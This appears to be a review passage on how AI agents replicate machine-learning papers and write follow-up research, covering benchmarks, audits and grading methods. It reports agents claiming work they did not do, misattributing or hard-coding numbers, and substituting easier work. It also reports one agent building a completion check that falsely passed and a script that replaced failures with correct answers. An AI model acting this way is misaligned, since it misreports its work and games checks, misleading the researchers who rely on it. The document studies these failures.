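One of each paper's authors helped write its rubric, which took several weeks per paper. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 conditions of three kinds: the code looks correct, the experiment ran, and the result matches the paper. Each condition has a weight that reflects its importance. Suppose the classifier paper's rubric had one condition of each kind, and the matching result counted double. An agent that wrote the right code and ran it, but didn't get the gain of 3.6 points, would score:

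$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0}{1 + 1 + 2} = 50\%$$

The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. This score includes partial credit, so it doesn't mean that the agent replicated a fifth of the papers or a fifth of the results.

Expert graders needed tens of hours per paper, so a model, o3-mini, graded each attempt instead, for about $66. Its verdicts had an $F_1$ of 0.83 against those of human experts, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts.

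Starace and colleagues also asked people with PhDs in machine learning to replicate three of the papers. After 48 hours of work they scored 41.4%, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same papers. The human score is the best of three attempts, so a typical attempt probably scored lower. Even the best attempts, with two days and the authors' clarifications, met less than half of the weighted conditions, so 100% is an unrealistic standard for an agent.

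Agents were better at writing plausible code than at getting results from it. On PaperBench Code-Dev, a version that grades only the code, o1 scored 43.4%, about twice the best average on the full test. The scripts agents wrote for the full test ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, though the limit was 12 hours. Many probably crashed early or ran only a small part of the study.

### Newer models and newer tests

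The score of 21.0% dates from April 2025, so it is weak evidence of how well current models would do. A higher score on the same 20 papers would be hard to interpret, though, because the papers and any code released with them have been public since 2024 and may be in newer models' training data.

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained an agent, Faraday, specifically to replicate papers. Faraday is a fairly small model, with 27 billion parameters, that hands programming to other coding agents. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it had not trained on. Since Faraday leaves the programming to others, its advantage probably comes from better decisions about which experiments to run and what to do when one fails. Hughes examined individual attempts and judged Faraday's approach more scientifically principled than that of the other two models.

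A model wrote the rubrics for Faraday's training, which avoided the weeks of work that each PaperBench rubric took. If the model misreads a paper, its rubric may reward agents that misread it the same way. Hughes reports that the automatic grades agreed with human ones, which makes this less likely to be a large problem.

Agents can also claim to have finished when they haven't. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had the agent list the claims of the paper it was replicating as targets and record evidence for each. The work counts as complete only when this evidence passes a check, regardless of the agent's final message. According to *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a summary of the study, agents matched all 158 targets in 12 runs on four papers.

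This perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the agent chose its own targets, and repeated runs divided the same paper into different targets. The runs also differed in how closely their numbers matched the published ones. The study shows that agents can complete some rebuilds, but four papers are too few to estimate how often they would succeed on papers chosen at random.

Other results from late 2026 are much worse. *Reproducing Papers, 10 Models Come to Grief* (Huang, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that ten models did badly on a test called PaperBenchX. *ChatGPT Hits a Wall* (Yunzhong, 2026), published the same day, contrasts OpenAI's mathematical proofs with a reproduction rate as low as 13.98%. A stricter test, or one that gives less partial credit, would produce lower scores, so these results don't mean that models have become worse since PaperBench. They do suggest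 that a model can prove hard theorems and still struggle to reproduce an experiment. Unlike a proof, a paper about an experiment usually doesn't contain everything needed to check it.

### Supplying what the paper leaves out

Authors often omit details that people in their field already know or that appear in cited papers. An agent can understand every sentence of a paper correctly and still lack those details.

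*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) tried to supply this knowledge with an "executable knowledge graph". For each paper an agent has to reproduce, software collects related papers with public code, breaks them into techniques, and links each technique to a short piece of code that implements it. A model then tests and repairs the code until it runs. In the classifier example, the graph might link "gradually lowered the learning rate" to a working schedule from an earlier paper. The system excludes the code repositories that PaperBench forbids.

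The study tested the graph on five papers from PaperBench Code-Dev. The table shows the scores of PaperCoder, an agent built for turning papers into code, when it ran on o3-mini:

| Subject of the paper | Without the graph | With the graph | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a training method reduces toxic text | 23.15 | 46.48 | +23.33 |
| Keeping generated text on topic | 50.37 | 63.13 | +12.76 |
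| Reinforcement learning without set tasks | 39.84 | 50.36 | +10.52 |
| Adapting a model while it is in use | 45.70 | 53.99 | +8.29 |
| Inferring the settings of a simulation | 52.48 | 52.08 | −0.40 |
| Average | 42.31 | 53.21 | +10.90 |

More than 40% of the total gain came from one paper, and another paper gained nothing. The scores are the best of three attempts and measure only the code, so they don't show that the agent reproduced more results. But the average also rose by at least 6.7 points with each of two other agents, so the benefit is unlikely to be pure luck.

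Removing the working code lowered the average most, by 4.56 points, compared with 1.05 points for removing the descriptions of techniques. But code also saves the agent programming work, so we can't attribute the whole drop to missing knowledge.

Irrelevant code can mislead an agent. When a model had neatly rewritten the code without any check that it was relevant, agents used code that resembled what they needed but did something different. A scientist might make the same mistake with an example from a similar paper, but would be more likely to notice that the technique was wrong.

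*AutoReproduce* (Zhao, Sang and colleagues, 2026) also looks for missing details in earlier work. By default, it picks the three most relevant papers that the original study cites, favouring those used as baselines, and reads their code. This is sensible because authors often copy their baselines' settings without mentioning it.

### Matching a result without the method

An agent can sometimes match a published number without understanding the paper, or even seeing it. *NatureBench* hides the published method and the source paper's identity from agents, and blocks them from searching the web.

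Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the 12 models, matched the published result on 47.8% of the 90 problems. Agents often succeeded by turning a scientific problem into a familiar kind of prediction task. This approach accounted for 45.5% of the successes that passed a check for shortcuts such as fabricated outputs.

If an agent can often reach the published score with a method of its own, a matching score doesn't show that it followed the paper. In the classifier example, an agent might reach 74.8% by training for twice as long, without implementing the new method correctly. Graders therefore have to check the code as well as the result, as PaperBench's rubrics require.

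The problems in *NatureBench* are not typical of science. *NatureBench* started with about 5,500 papers and kept those with public data, a claim to the best performance so far, and a score that a program could compute. Agents can test many ideas quickly on such problems, which they can't do when each attempt requires a laboratory experiment.

### An audit of ICML 2026

On July 22, 2026, the company SAI published an audit of the 168 papers that ICML had selected from 23,918 submissions for oral presentation that year. SAI's agents read each paper, downloaded its code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with the paper's claims. Because the agents mainly reran existing experiments, the audit tests the released materials more than it tests how well agents understand a method.

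*OpenAI Researcher: We No Longer Read Papers* (Jiqizhixin, 2026) reports that only 104 of the papers had public code and that SAI completed 105 reproductions. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in just eight. *AI Checks 100 Years of Papers* (Cheng, 2026) gives the same two counts but attributes them to the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. The share of papers above 80% is therefore 7.6% if the counts cover all 105 reproductions, or 8.7% if they cover only those 92 papers.

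Cheng also writes that 58 of the 92 papers could not be reproduced, which overstates the result. Agents reproduced no more than 40% of the claims in each of those papers, so an agent may have confirmed a third of the claims in some.

The median score was between 28% and 30%. It rose to between 42% and 50% when SAI excluded experiments that had not run, had stopped early or needed more computing power than was available. Many of the failures are therefore not evidence for or against the published results.

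Computing costs help explain this. SAI estimated that fully rerunning a typical paper would cost about $8,900 at Google's public prices. The estimate was above $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers and almost $2.2 million for the most expensive. Few reviewers could afford to rerun such a study, even with all the necessary files.

Other obstacles included missing files, incomplete instructions and software that no longer worked. Four papers depended on AI models that their providers had withdrawn, so nobody can now repeat those experiments exactly.

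Some problems were visible without a full rerun. One paper's main claimed advantage was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but in the version its authors released, the figure was 6.31%. Another paper included a table of scores from a model judge, but its code contained neither the judge nor any script that could produce the table. An audit of the papers' text alone would probably have missed both problems.

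### The open reproduction challenge

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, organised a much larger effort with alphaXiv, a site for discussing papers. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide for participants' agents, set the goal of reproducing the major claims of every paper at the conference. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that 1,221 people took part over 19 days. Their agents produced 6,816 logbooks, which recorded attempts on 2,226 papers:

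| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 (12%) |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
| Different teams reached conflicting results | 242 (11%) |

The categories overlap. An automated judge assessed the logbooks, so the totals are less reliable than a count checked by experts. The papers averaged 16 claims each, so verifying at least one claim in a paper is an easy standard to meet.

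According to Hugging Face, the rules also let participants replace an expensive commercial model with a similar open one, as long as the model wasn't part of the paper's contribution. They had to document the change, but the attempt could still count as a full reproduction. This made many studies affordable to test, though an attempt that uses a different model partly tests whether the finding generalises.

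Reproductions on a much smaller scale had a separate label, "toy". A logbook in Ighomena's *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* records a test of a claim that a system for recommending AI agents also works in a new marketplace. In the substitute experiment, a model answered four of five mathematics problems correctly. The logbook describes this as "directionally consistent" with the claim and labels it as toy scale. But five mathematics answers are almost no evidence about recommendations in a marketplace, so a scientist shouldn't count this attempt in the paper's favour.

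Participants in the challenge also found real mistakes, including a flawed theorem about robustness and a paper whose code optimised a different quantity from the one in its theory. In another case, the filler tokens that make texts equal in length had distorted the evaluation. Authors confirmed several findings and began to correct their papers. However, further review showed that some claims participants had reported as false were correct.

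### Why a reproduction fails

Suppose an agent rebuilds the classifier experiment and gets 72.1% instead of 74.8%. This number alone doesn't show what went wrong. The main possibilities call for different evidence:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The agent misread the paper | Its code contradicts something the paper states clearly |
| The paper omits a detail | The code follows the paper, and the result depends on a setting that the paper doesn't give |
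| Code, data, a model or computing power is unavailable | The original experiment can't run |
| The published result is wrong | The authors' own method fails to give the result in repeated runs |

A scientist can start by comparing the agent's code with the paper. If the agent trained the small classifier and the paper reports 74.8% for the large one, the agent misread the paper, unless its notes name the large classifier. In that case, the agent understood the paper and made a programming mistake.

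If the code agrees with everything in the paper, the scientist can next list the choices the agent had to make for itself. For example, the paper may not specify how fast the learning rate should fall. The scientist can try several plausible speeds or ask the authors which one they used. If using their value brings the accuracy to 74.8%, the omission explains the failure. A value from the authors is stronger evidence than one found by trial and error, because one of many settings may reach 74.8% by luck.

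Released code provides another check. If it produces 74.8% while a faithful rebuild from the paper gives 72.1%, the code must contain something the paper omits or misdescribes. An agent that follows the paper's equation exactly will fail if the released code uses a different one, as in the mismatch found in the reproduction challenge. Counting that failure as a reading error would be unfair.

Such mismatches are common. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI agent to compare 100 randomly chosen papers from a leading AI conference with their code. The audit could retrieve released code for 87 of them. The agent reported 609 discrepancies in those 87, mostly missing code and differences between what the paper described and what the code did. It could find the code behind every result it traced for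 only 8% of the sample.

Most of the discrepancies appear to be real. Eleven machine-learning researchers examined 120 of them and judged two incorrect and another ten trivial. If the other reports are similar, many agents that rebuild a study from its paper will run into a gap or a mistake in the description.

*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides another record of these obstacles, drawn from problems that people had reported on the code pages of 1,149 machine-learning papers. If someone reported an obstacle before an agent attempted the reproduction, that is good evidence that the agent didn't cause it.

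Tests can also separate some causes of failure in advance. O'Connell's *ClaroAI-Bench* scores attempts to reproduce 35 biomedical papers in five parts: finding the data, getting access to it, obtaining the code, rebuilding the software environment and reproducing the results. An attempt can then lose points for access because patient records are confidential, without implying that the agent misread the paper. The scores also depend on the agent's tools, as an agent with only basic command-line access reproduced none of the results.

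Several attempts by different agents are more informative than one. If one agent gets 74.8% from the paper and another gets 72.1%, the paper evidently contains enough information for at least one agent, and the scientist can compare the two programs to find the difference. The 242 papers with conflicting results in the challenge would be well suited to this. But agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between different models or between a model and a person.

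Showing that a published result is wrong takes the most work. If a paper reports 74.8% for a classifier and the authors' code gives 72.1% in one run, the difference could be due to chance, since training involves random choices. If 20 runs with the original data and settings all give between 71.5% and 72.5%, the published figure was probably a mistake or a lucky run. A theorem is easier to refute, because one valid counterexample is enough.

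A successful reproduction can also be misleading if the experiment is too short. Some claims in the challenge held at first and failed only after more steps than the tests had included. An agent that stops as soon as its number matches the paper's would confirm such a claim.

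## Follow-up papers written by AI agents

A grader can't check a follow-up study against a published result, because nobody has done the work yet. For example, a scientist might ask an agent to find out whether the classifier paper's training method also helps with medical scans. The agent could then write a polished paper describing an experiment it never ran.

Lee, Kim and colleagues dealt with this in *Into the Unknown* (October 2026) by having scientists set the conditions for success before any agent started.

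### The task and its conditions

Ten scientists with ties to US Department of Energy laboratories contributed 15 problems based on their own papers, in subjects including quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry and materials science. For each paper, one of its authors proposed a research direction that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. About half of the directions are exploratory, such as finding out where a method fails, so the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question.

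Each agent received the paper as text, its code and data, and a long task description. The description gave the background and listed what had to stay the same as in the original study, along with every condition the grader would apply. Claude Opus 5 drafted the descriptions and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. Agents could use the internet and had no time limit. When an agent stopped, a program restarted it up to five times so it could review and improve its work.

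The agent submits a paper, its code and its logs, which have to meet three conditions:

- **Integrity:** the paper describes the work truthfully. Every reported number must trace back to a log, for example.
- **Completeness:** the submission contains everything the task requires, such as a plan written before the final experiments.
- **Sufficiency:** the work meets the scientist's own standard for a successful follow-up.

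Each condition had many rubric items. GPT-6 Astra graded every submission four times, and an item counted as passed if it passed in at least three of the four gradings. A submission succeeded only if it passed every item.

### One problem from paper to grade

One of the 15 papers, by Mitchell Wood and Aidan Thompson (2018), is about SNAP, a method for simulating materials. A simulation of a metal has to calculate the forces between its atoms many times. SNAP reduces the computation needed by learning from examples. It first describes each atom's surroundings as a list of numbers, using rules that people designed. A formula fitted to the examples then converts the list into an energy, and the forces are calculated from how the energy changes when atoms move.

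The follow-up replaces the recipe with a description that a model learns. The agent has to keep the rest of SNAP's form, so that any gain comes from the new description. The main targets are:

- On tantalum, the metal in the original study, the new method's errors must be no larger than SNAP's.
- The agent must measure how accuracy changes as the training data grows from 5% to 95% of the total. The best outcome is to match SNAP's full accuracy with at most half of the data.
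- The method must also be tested on at least one of molybdenum, niobium and rhenium. Rhenium is the hardest because its crystal structure is different.

The scientist's edits made the comparison fairer. The draft had let an agent base its main result on one group of atomic arrangements, and the scientist asked for the result to cover all groups. Another edit required both methods to learn from exactly the same data.

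Lee and colleagues describe a run by GPT-5.6 Sol that fits this problem, although they don't name it. The agent's method beat the original when trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest, but did worse when fitted to all of the data. After many attempts to improve it, the agent noted that the method also missed the data target and did worse on all three other metals. It then wrote the paper and checked that its records were complete. None of GPT-5.6 Sol's 15 submissions, including this one, fully met either the completeness or the sufficiency condition.

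The agent could have started again with a different kind of description, since it had no deadline and GPT-5.6 Sol's median run lasted only 2.9 hours. Still, a negative result can be good science, and a learned description may simply not beat SNAP.

### None of 135 submissions met every condition

Nine agents attempted all 15 problems. The table shows how many submissions passed the integrity check, and the average share of rubric items they passed:

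| Agent | Passed integrity (of 15) | Integrity items | Completeness and sufficiency items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% | 51.8% |
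| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% |

Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check. Only one, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete. It passed the integrity check but fell short of the scientist's standard.

The all-or-nothing rule explains part of this. A submission had about 18 integrity items on average. If an agent had a 90% chance of passing each one, independently of the others, its chance of passing them all would be:

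$$0.9^{18} \approx 15\%$$

Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 90% of its integrity items but passed the whole integrity check on only 4 of 15 problems (27%). Requiring every item to pass is reasonable for integrity, since one false claim can ruin a paper. It is harsher for completeness, where 128 of the 135 submissions failed because of inadequate files or records. Only 83 missed the scientist's targets for the results, so some of the other 52 may contain better science than their grades suggest. No scientist has attempted the same problems under the same rules, and a good human paper might fail some items too.

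The most common integrity failures were mismatches between the paper and its code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the records (85) and claims of work the agent had not done (68). Only two submissions contained results that the agent had hard-coded and presented as computed.

Lee and colleagues read the work records of 64 submissions to see how the problems arose. In 58, the agent accepted a weak check as proof that its work was complete. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement and wrote this down instead of fixing it. In 21, it replaced the required work with something smaller or easier.

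Claude Fable 5 made the first of these mistakes in a quantum-computing project. It planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one, leaving out four experiments. The agent then built its completion check from the program's schedule instead of the plan, so the check showed all 41 scheduled runs as finished. Later reviews relied on that result.

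### Real numbers in the wrong place

A number that contradicts the records could be an invention or a mistake. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two. They selected 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions and searched the agent's files for the source of each.

Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Another 158 were traceable, meaning that a file gave the same value for the same quantity. That left 53 unsupported numbers. The annotators could find no source for six of them. The other 47 were misattributed. They were real values from elsewhere in the agent's files. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed.

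The table gives some examples:

| What the paper reports | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| An accuracy measure of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline's result |
| An average error over three runs | One run's error |
| An error of 0.144 for a control experiment | A different version of the model |
| A 1.57-fold increase in the number of quantum operations | The time one step took, in seconds |

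The six missing numbers may not be invented either. Some came from earlier papers, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them. But a misattributed number can mislead a reader as badly as an invented one. If an agent reports the baseline's accuracy as its own method's, the comparison is false even though both experiments took place.

The judge's records also show more careless reporting than overt cheating. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repeated runs when the agent had done nine. Items that compared the paper with the code failed 52% of the time, compared with 1% for items about hard-coded results. We can't tell from these records whether an agent knew that a statement was false.

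### Tracing a number to its source

Automatically searching the agent's files for a reported value misses most unsupported numbers. This check accepted between 87% and 95% of them, depending on the sample. A misattributed number passes because its value does appear somewhere in the files, which can hold thousands of numbers. One reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, none of them the right one.

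Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around a number with the label on each matching entry. Suppose an agent's paper says that the "large classifier reached 74.8% accuracy", and a results file contains 0.748 under the label "large, new method, accuracy". The checker works in three steps:

1. It finds every entry in the results files that rounds to the reported number. It ignores the paper, the code and the agent's notes, since a number in those isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.
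2. It scores each entry by how many words its label shares with the text around the number.
3. It repeats the search for ten wrong values close to the real one, such as 74.6% and 75.0%. These are called decoys.

The score is:

$$\frac{\text{shared words}}{\sqrt{\text{distinct words in both}} \times \sqrt{\text{words in the claim}}}$$

Here the claim and the label have four words each and share two, "large" and "accuracy", which leaves six distinct words:

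$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{6} \times \sqrt{4}} \approx 0.41$$

The checker certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high. The decoys help prevent coincidental matches in files with many similar results, but the checker can still certify a number that belongs to a different result. If the 0.748 belonged to the small classifier, its label would share only the word "accuracy" with the claim and score 0.19. The checker would still certify it if every decoy scored lower.

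In practice such mistakes were uncommon. The checker certified 85 of the labelled numbers, and 78 of them (92%) were traceable. But it certified only about a third of all traceable numbers. In a set of papers not used to design it, 19 of the 31 numbers it didn't certify were traceable. A missing certificate is therefore a reason to check a number rather than reject it, since most uncertified numbers have a real source.

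Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, accepted nearly all of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. When it and the checker both accepted a number, they were right in 51 of 52 cases. A sensible procedure is to let the checker certify what it can and use a model to rank the rest for human review.

The checker also ran on 99 complete submissions. It certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but 8% to 17% for each of the other agents. GPT-6 Astra's figure comes from only four papers. Claude Opus 5.5's share was 14%, although the judge rated its integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The judge has only two or three items per paper about tracing numbers, so it may have checked the headline results and missed problems in the rest.

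A certificate does not show whether the experiment was sound. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe, agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. Each result could be traced to a real run and still give a false impression of the method.

### A second judge passed twice as many papers

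GPT-6 Astra graded the submissions, including its own, and came first. To see how much the verdicts depended on the judge, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions for integrity with the same rubrics. GPT-6 Astra had passed six of the 30. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12, including seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed.

Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and those with open weights third, so this ranking is more trustworthy than the total of 114 failures. Nobody has examined the judges' disagreements to find out which judge was right. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the sample was too small to tell whether it favoured them.

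Lee and colleagues compared the original judge with the researchers who wrote the source papers, who each read three of the resulting follow-ups without knowing which agent had written them. The judge agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a follow-up had met its goal. The rubrics covered about three-quarters of their criticisms of scientific quality and impact, and the judge agreed with 64% of those. The comparison used only criticisms of follow-ups that had failed, so it can't show whether the judge would recognise a successful one.

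### Two unpublished conference papers

The problems in *Into the Unknown* come with detailed instructions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents much more freedom to work on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but were not yet public. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it has seen before.

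The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful computers. They received the question but not the paper. The original authors graded the two resulting papers as conference reviewers would and rejected both, giving the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1.

The agents managed the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing most of the faults they met, but they abandoned good ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas planned to explore three methods for up to 48 hours, but settled on the first after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original study, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

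AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same weaknesses. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the second question with different software, it used its whole budget in just over two days, again without finding anything new.

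Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a conclusion more appealing. In *Into the Unknown*, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 problems, but that check also counts honest mistakes, such as a wrong number of training rounds. The agents working to NeurIPS's standard also had a safeguard, because the main agent was instructed to double-check its helpers. It caught five false or invented results before they reached the paper.

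Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the team had publicly doubted that AI would soon improve itself without human help, which the team discloses as a possible bias. They published the reviews, so other experts can judge whether the rejections were fair.

### A thousand economics papers

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott generated their 1,000 papers on economic policy between January and April 2026. They later scanned them all with an AI checker tested on their CRED benchmark. Every paper had at least one error, and 842 had a severe one, according to an article in *The Economist* that Cowen quotes. Some of these errors invalidated a paper's main result.

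False alarms probably don't explain most of the 842. Suppose the checker caught every severe error but also wrongly flagged half of the papers that had none. If $x$ is the number of papers with a real severe error, then:

$$x + 0.5 \times (1000 - x) = 842$$

This gives $x = 684$, so more than two-thirds of the papers would have a severe error even if the checker were very unreliable. The true number would be higher if the checker missed some. Which errors count as severe depends on the checker's definitions.

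Refine's check of journal papers found a serious error in one in ten. That figure isn't directly comparable with the one for the 1,000 AI papers, because the checks used different tools and standards. Editors had also selected the journal papers from many submissions, while the AI papers are closer to first drafts.

An agent with good access to a checker could correct some of its errors before anyone else read the paper, but a dull research question would be harder to fix. In one comparison that Cowen mentions, the AI papers differed from published ones mostly in their ideas, not in their execution.

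### Agents that reviewed one another

Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the company alphaXiv led *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 study in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies in 12 weeks. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Maier (2026) gives a detailed account in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them. A record like this would prevent many misattributed numbers. Agents that audited headline findings against these files reproduced every claim they tested.

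Reviewing from the text alone worked badly. At a journal founded by one laboratory's agents, referees who saw only the text caught the problem in 11 of 16 flawed drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because the authors had described the limitation. The referees evidently reacted to the mention of a problem and could barely tell whether it had been fixed.

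Reading the code was much more effective. An agent acting as editor examined three submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. In one, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own study and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% without the leak, and the agent withdrew the paper.

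Another editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the authors' data. Major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones did so in 24 of 120. The referees therefore found many real problems but often misjudged which ones mattered.

The agents were also poor at interpreting their results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, the agents treated this as proof that no effect existed. This is a basic statistical mistake, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. One plotted thousands of errors caused by a request limit and described them as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

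Two Gemini models compared 202 of the studies with human papers from the same months. They rated the agents' work about two points higher out of 10 for rigour, but the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. The agents' work scored only 0.39 points lower for novelty, but Times Higher Education made that difference its headline in *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026).

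The gap was much larger in what the papers contributed. Of the agents' 125 core studies on continual learning (training models on new tasks without losing old skills), 20% introduced something new, such as a method or a test, compared with 90% of 166 human papers on the subject. Only 11% of the agents' studies proposed a solution that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 76% of the human papers. The comparison is unfair to the agents because conferences had accepted all of the human papers, but selection is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

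About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and agents that shared a model tended to miss the same problems. MoltJournal, another journal for AI agents, tries to avoid this by choosing reviewers from different model families where it can (Torres, 2026, *No. 036*).

### How many failures come from misreading

An agent that misunderstands a source paper can still run good experiments and report them honestly, but the experiments will address the wrong question. None of these studies measured how often this happened, though the work records show that some failures had other causes.

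Claude Fable 5 understood what the task required, since its plan listed the experiments that its program later left out. Claude Opus 4.8 also knew what it was supposed to do in another quantum-computing problem, but it skipped some required runs because they needed a lot of computation and argued that their results would match ones it already had. The failures in the NeurIPS attempts came from poor experiments and weak judgment. The authors who graded those attempts said that the agents' first ideas resembled their own, which would be unlikely if the agents had misunderstood the questions.

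Other evidence does suggest a shallow reading of earlier work. The scientist who read a follow-up to the SNAP paper complained that it summarised earlier studies without explaining how they had led to the new method. The judge gave this follow-up high marks for engaging with the literature because it compared its method with several others. Across *Into the Unknown*, 63 submissions failed items on literature or originality. The two NeurIPS attempts cited 16 and 36 works, while the original papers cited 52 and 69.

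The clearest misreading in *Into the Unknown* is in Claude Opus 5's draft of a task description for a chemistry problem. Claude wrote that a certain warning signal in a model rises with the model's errors. The scientist corrected this, because the original paper had shown it only for models trained with that signal as part of their objective. An agent that made the same mistake could build a follow-up paper on a signal that didn't work.

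Corrections like this one made the task easier to understand, so the test probably shows fewer misreadings than agents would make on their own. The agents also received the original code, so they could run the baseline without fully understanding it. For the 120 submissions that didn't follow the required method, the grades don't show whether the agent had misunderstood the method, forgotten it or decided to save time.

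Misattributed numbers are similarly ambiguous, because the labels show where a number came from but not why the agent misattributed it. An agent that reports the baseline's result as its own may have misread a table in its files, much as a model can give a real value from the wrong group in a figure. Or it may have read the table correctly and made a mistake while writing.

We can learn even less about misreading from the economics papers and the 936 studies, because the agents weren't assigned a single paper to follow up, so a grader couldn't check their account of it against the original. A study by Benjamin Kohler and colleagues, which Cowen also mentions, comes closer to measuring misreading. AI reproduced 48 social-science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. Problems with the AI's work and with the original papers caused roughly equal shares of the discrepancies,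 and with better models the balance shifted towards the human errors. But a problem with the AI's work could be either a misreading or a programming mistake.

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues asked scientists whether each follow-up to their own papers met its goal, what its main weaknesses were and how it compared with the original in quality. They did not ask the scientists to mark sentences that described the original work wrongly, which could have helped show whether the agents had misread it. A future test could ask for this, and also have agents explain the source paper before they start work. If an agent explained the method correctly and then implemented a different one, misreading would be an unlikely cause of the difference.

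## What reading errors mean for research copilots and automated research

Even a reader that seldom makes mistakes can spoil a project that depends on many facts at once. Suppose an agent sets out to improve on the classifier paper. It needs the large version's accuracy, the learning rate, the scores of rival methods in other papers and so on, 20 facts in all, and a mistake in any one of them would ruin the comparison. If the agent reads each fact correctly with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, the chance that it reads all $k$ facts correctly is $p^k$. At 95% accuracy:

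$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Almost two in three such projects would start with at least one wrong fact. The table gives the chance of getting every fact right:

| Facts needed | 95% accuracy | 99% accuracy | 99.5% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 98% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 61% |

The 95% figure is only an illustration. A model's real accuracy depends on the kind of fact and on whether it reads text or page images.

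### How much a checker helps

Now suppose a checker catches 90% of the misreadings, and the agent corrects them. Only a tenth of the original 5% remain, so each fact is right with probability 0.995:

$$(1 - 0.05 \times 0.1)^{20} = 0.995^{20} \approx 0.90$$

A checker that misses one error in ten therefore raises the chance of a clean start from 36% to 90%, which is a good reason to have agents check their reading before they run anything. But if the checker also wrongly changed 1% of the correct facts, that chance would fall to about 75%.

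Both results assume that errors are independent, but they often aren't. If software scrambles a table, an agent may get every number in it wrong, while an agent with a clean copy gets them all right. When errors cluster like this, more projects have no reading errors than $p^k$ implies. In the extreme case, where an agent reads a project's facts either all correctly or all wrongly, 95% of projects would start without reading errors.

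But a cause that affects many facts can also affect the checker. Suppose half of the misreadings come from lost table headings or from confusions that the reader and the checker share, and the checker catches none of these. If it still catches 90% of the rest, it catches 45% overall:

$$(1 - 0.05 \times 0.55)^{20} = 0.9725^{20} \approx 0.57$$

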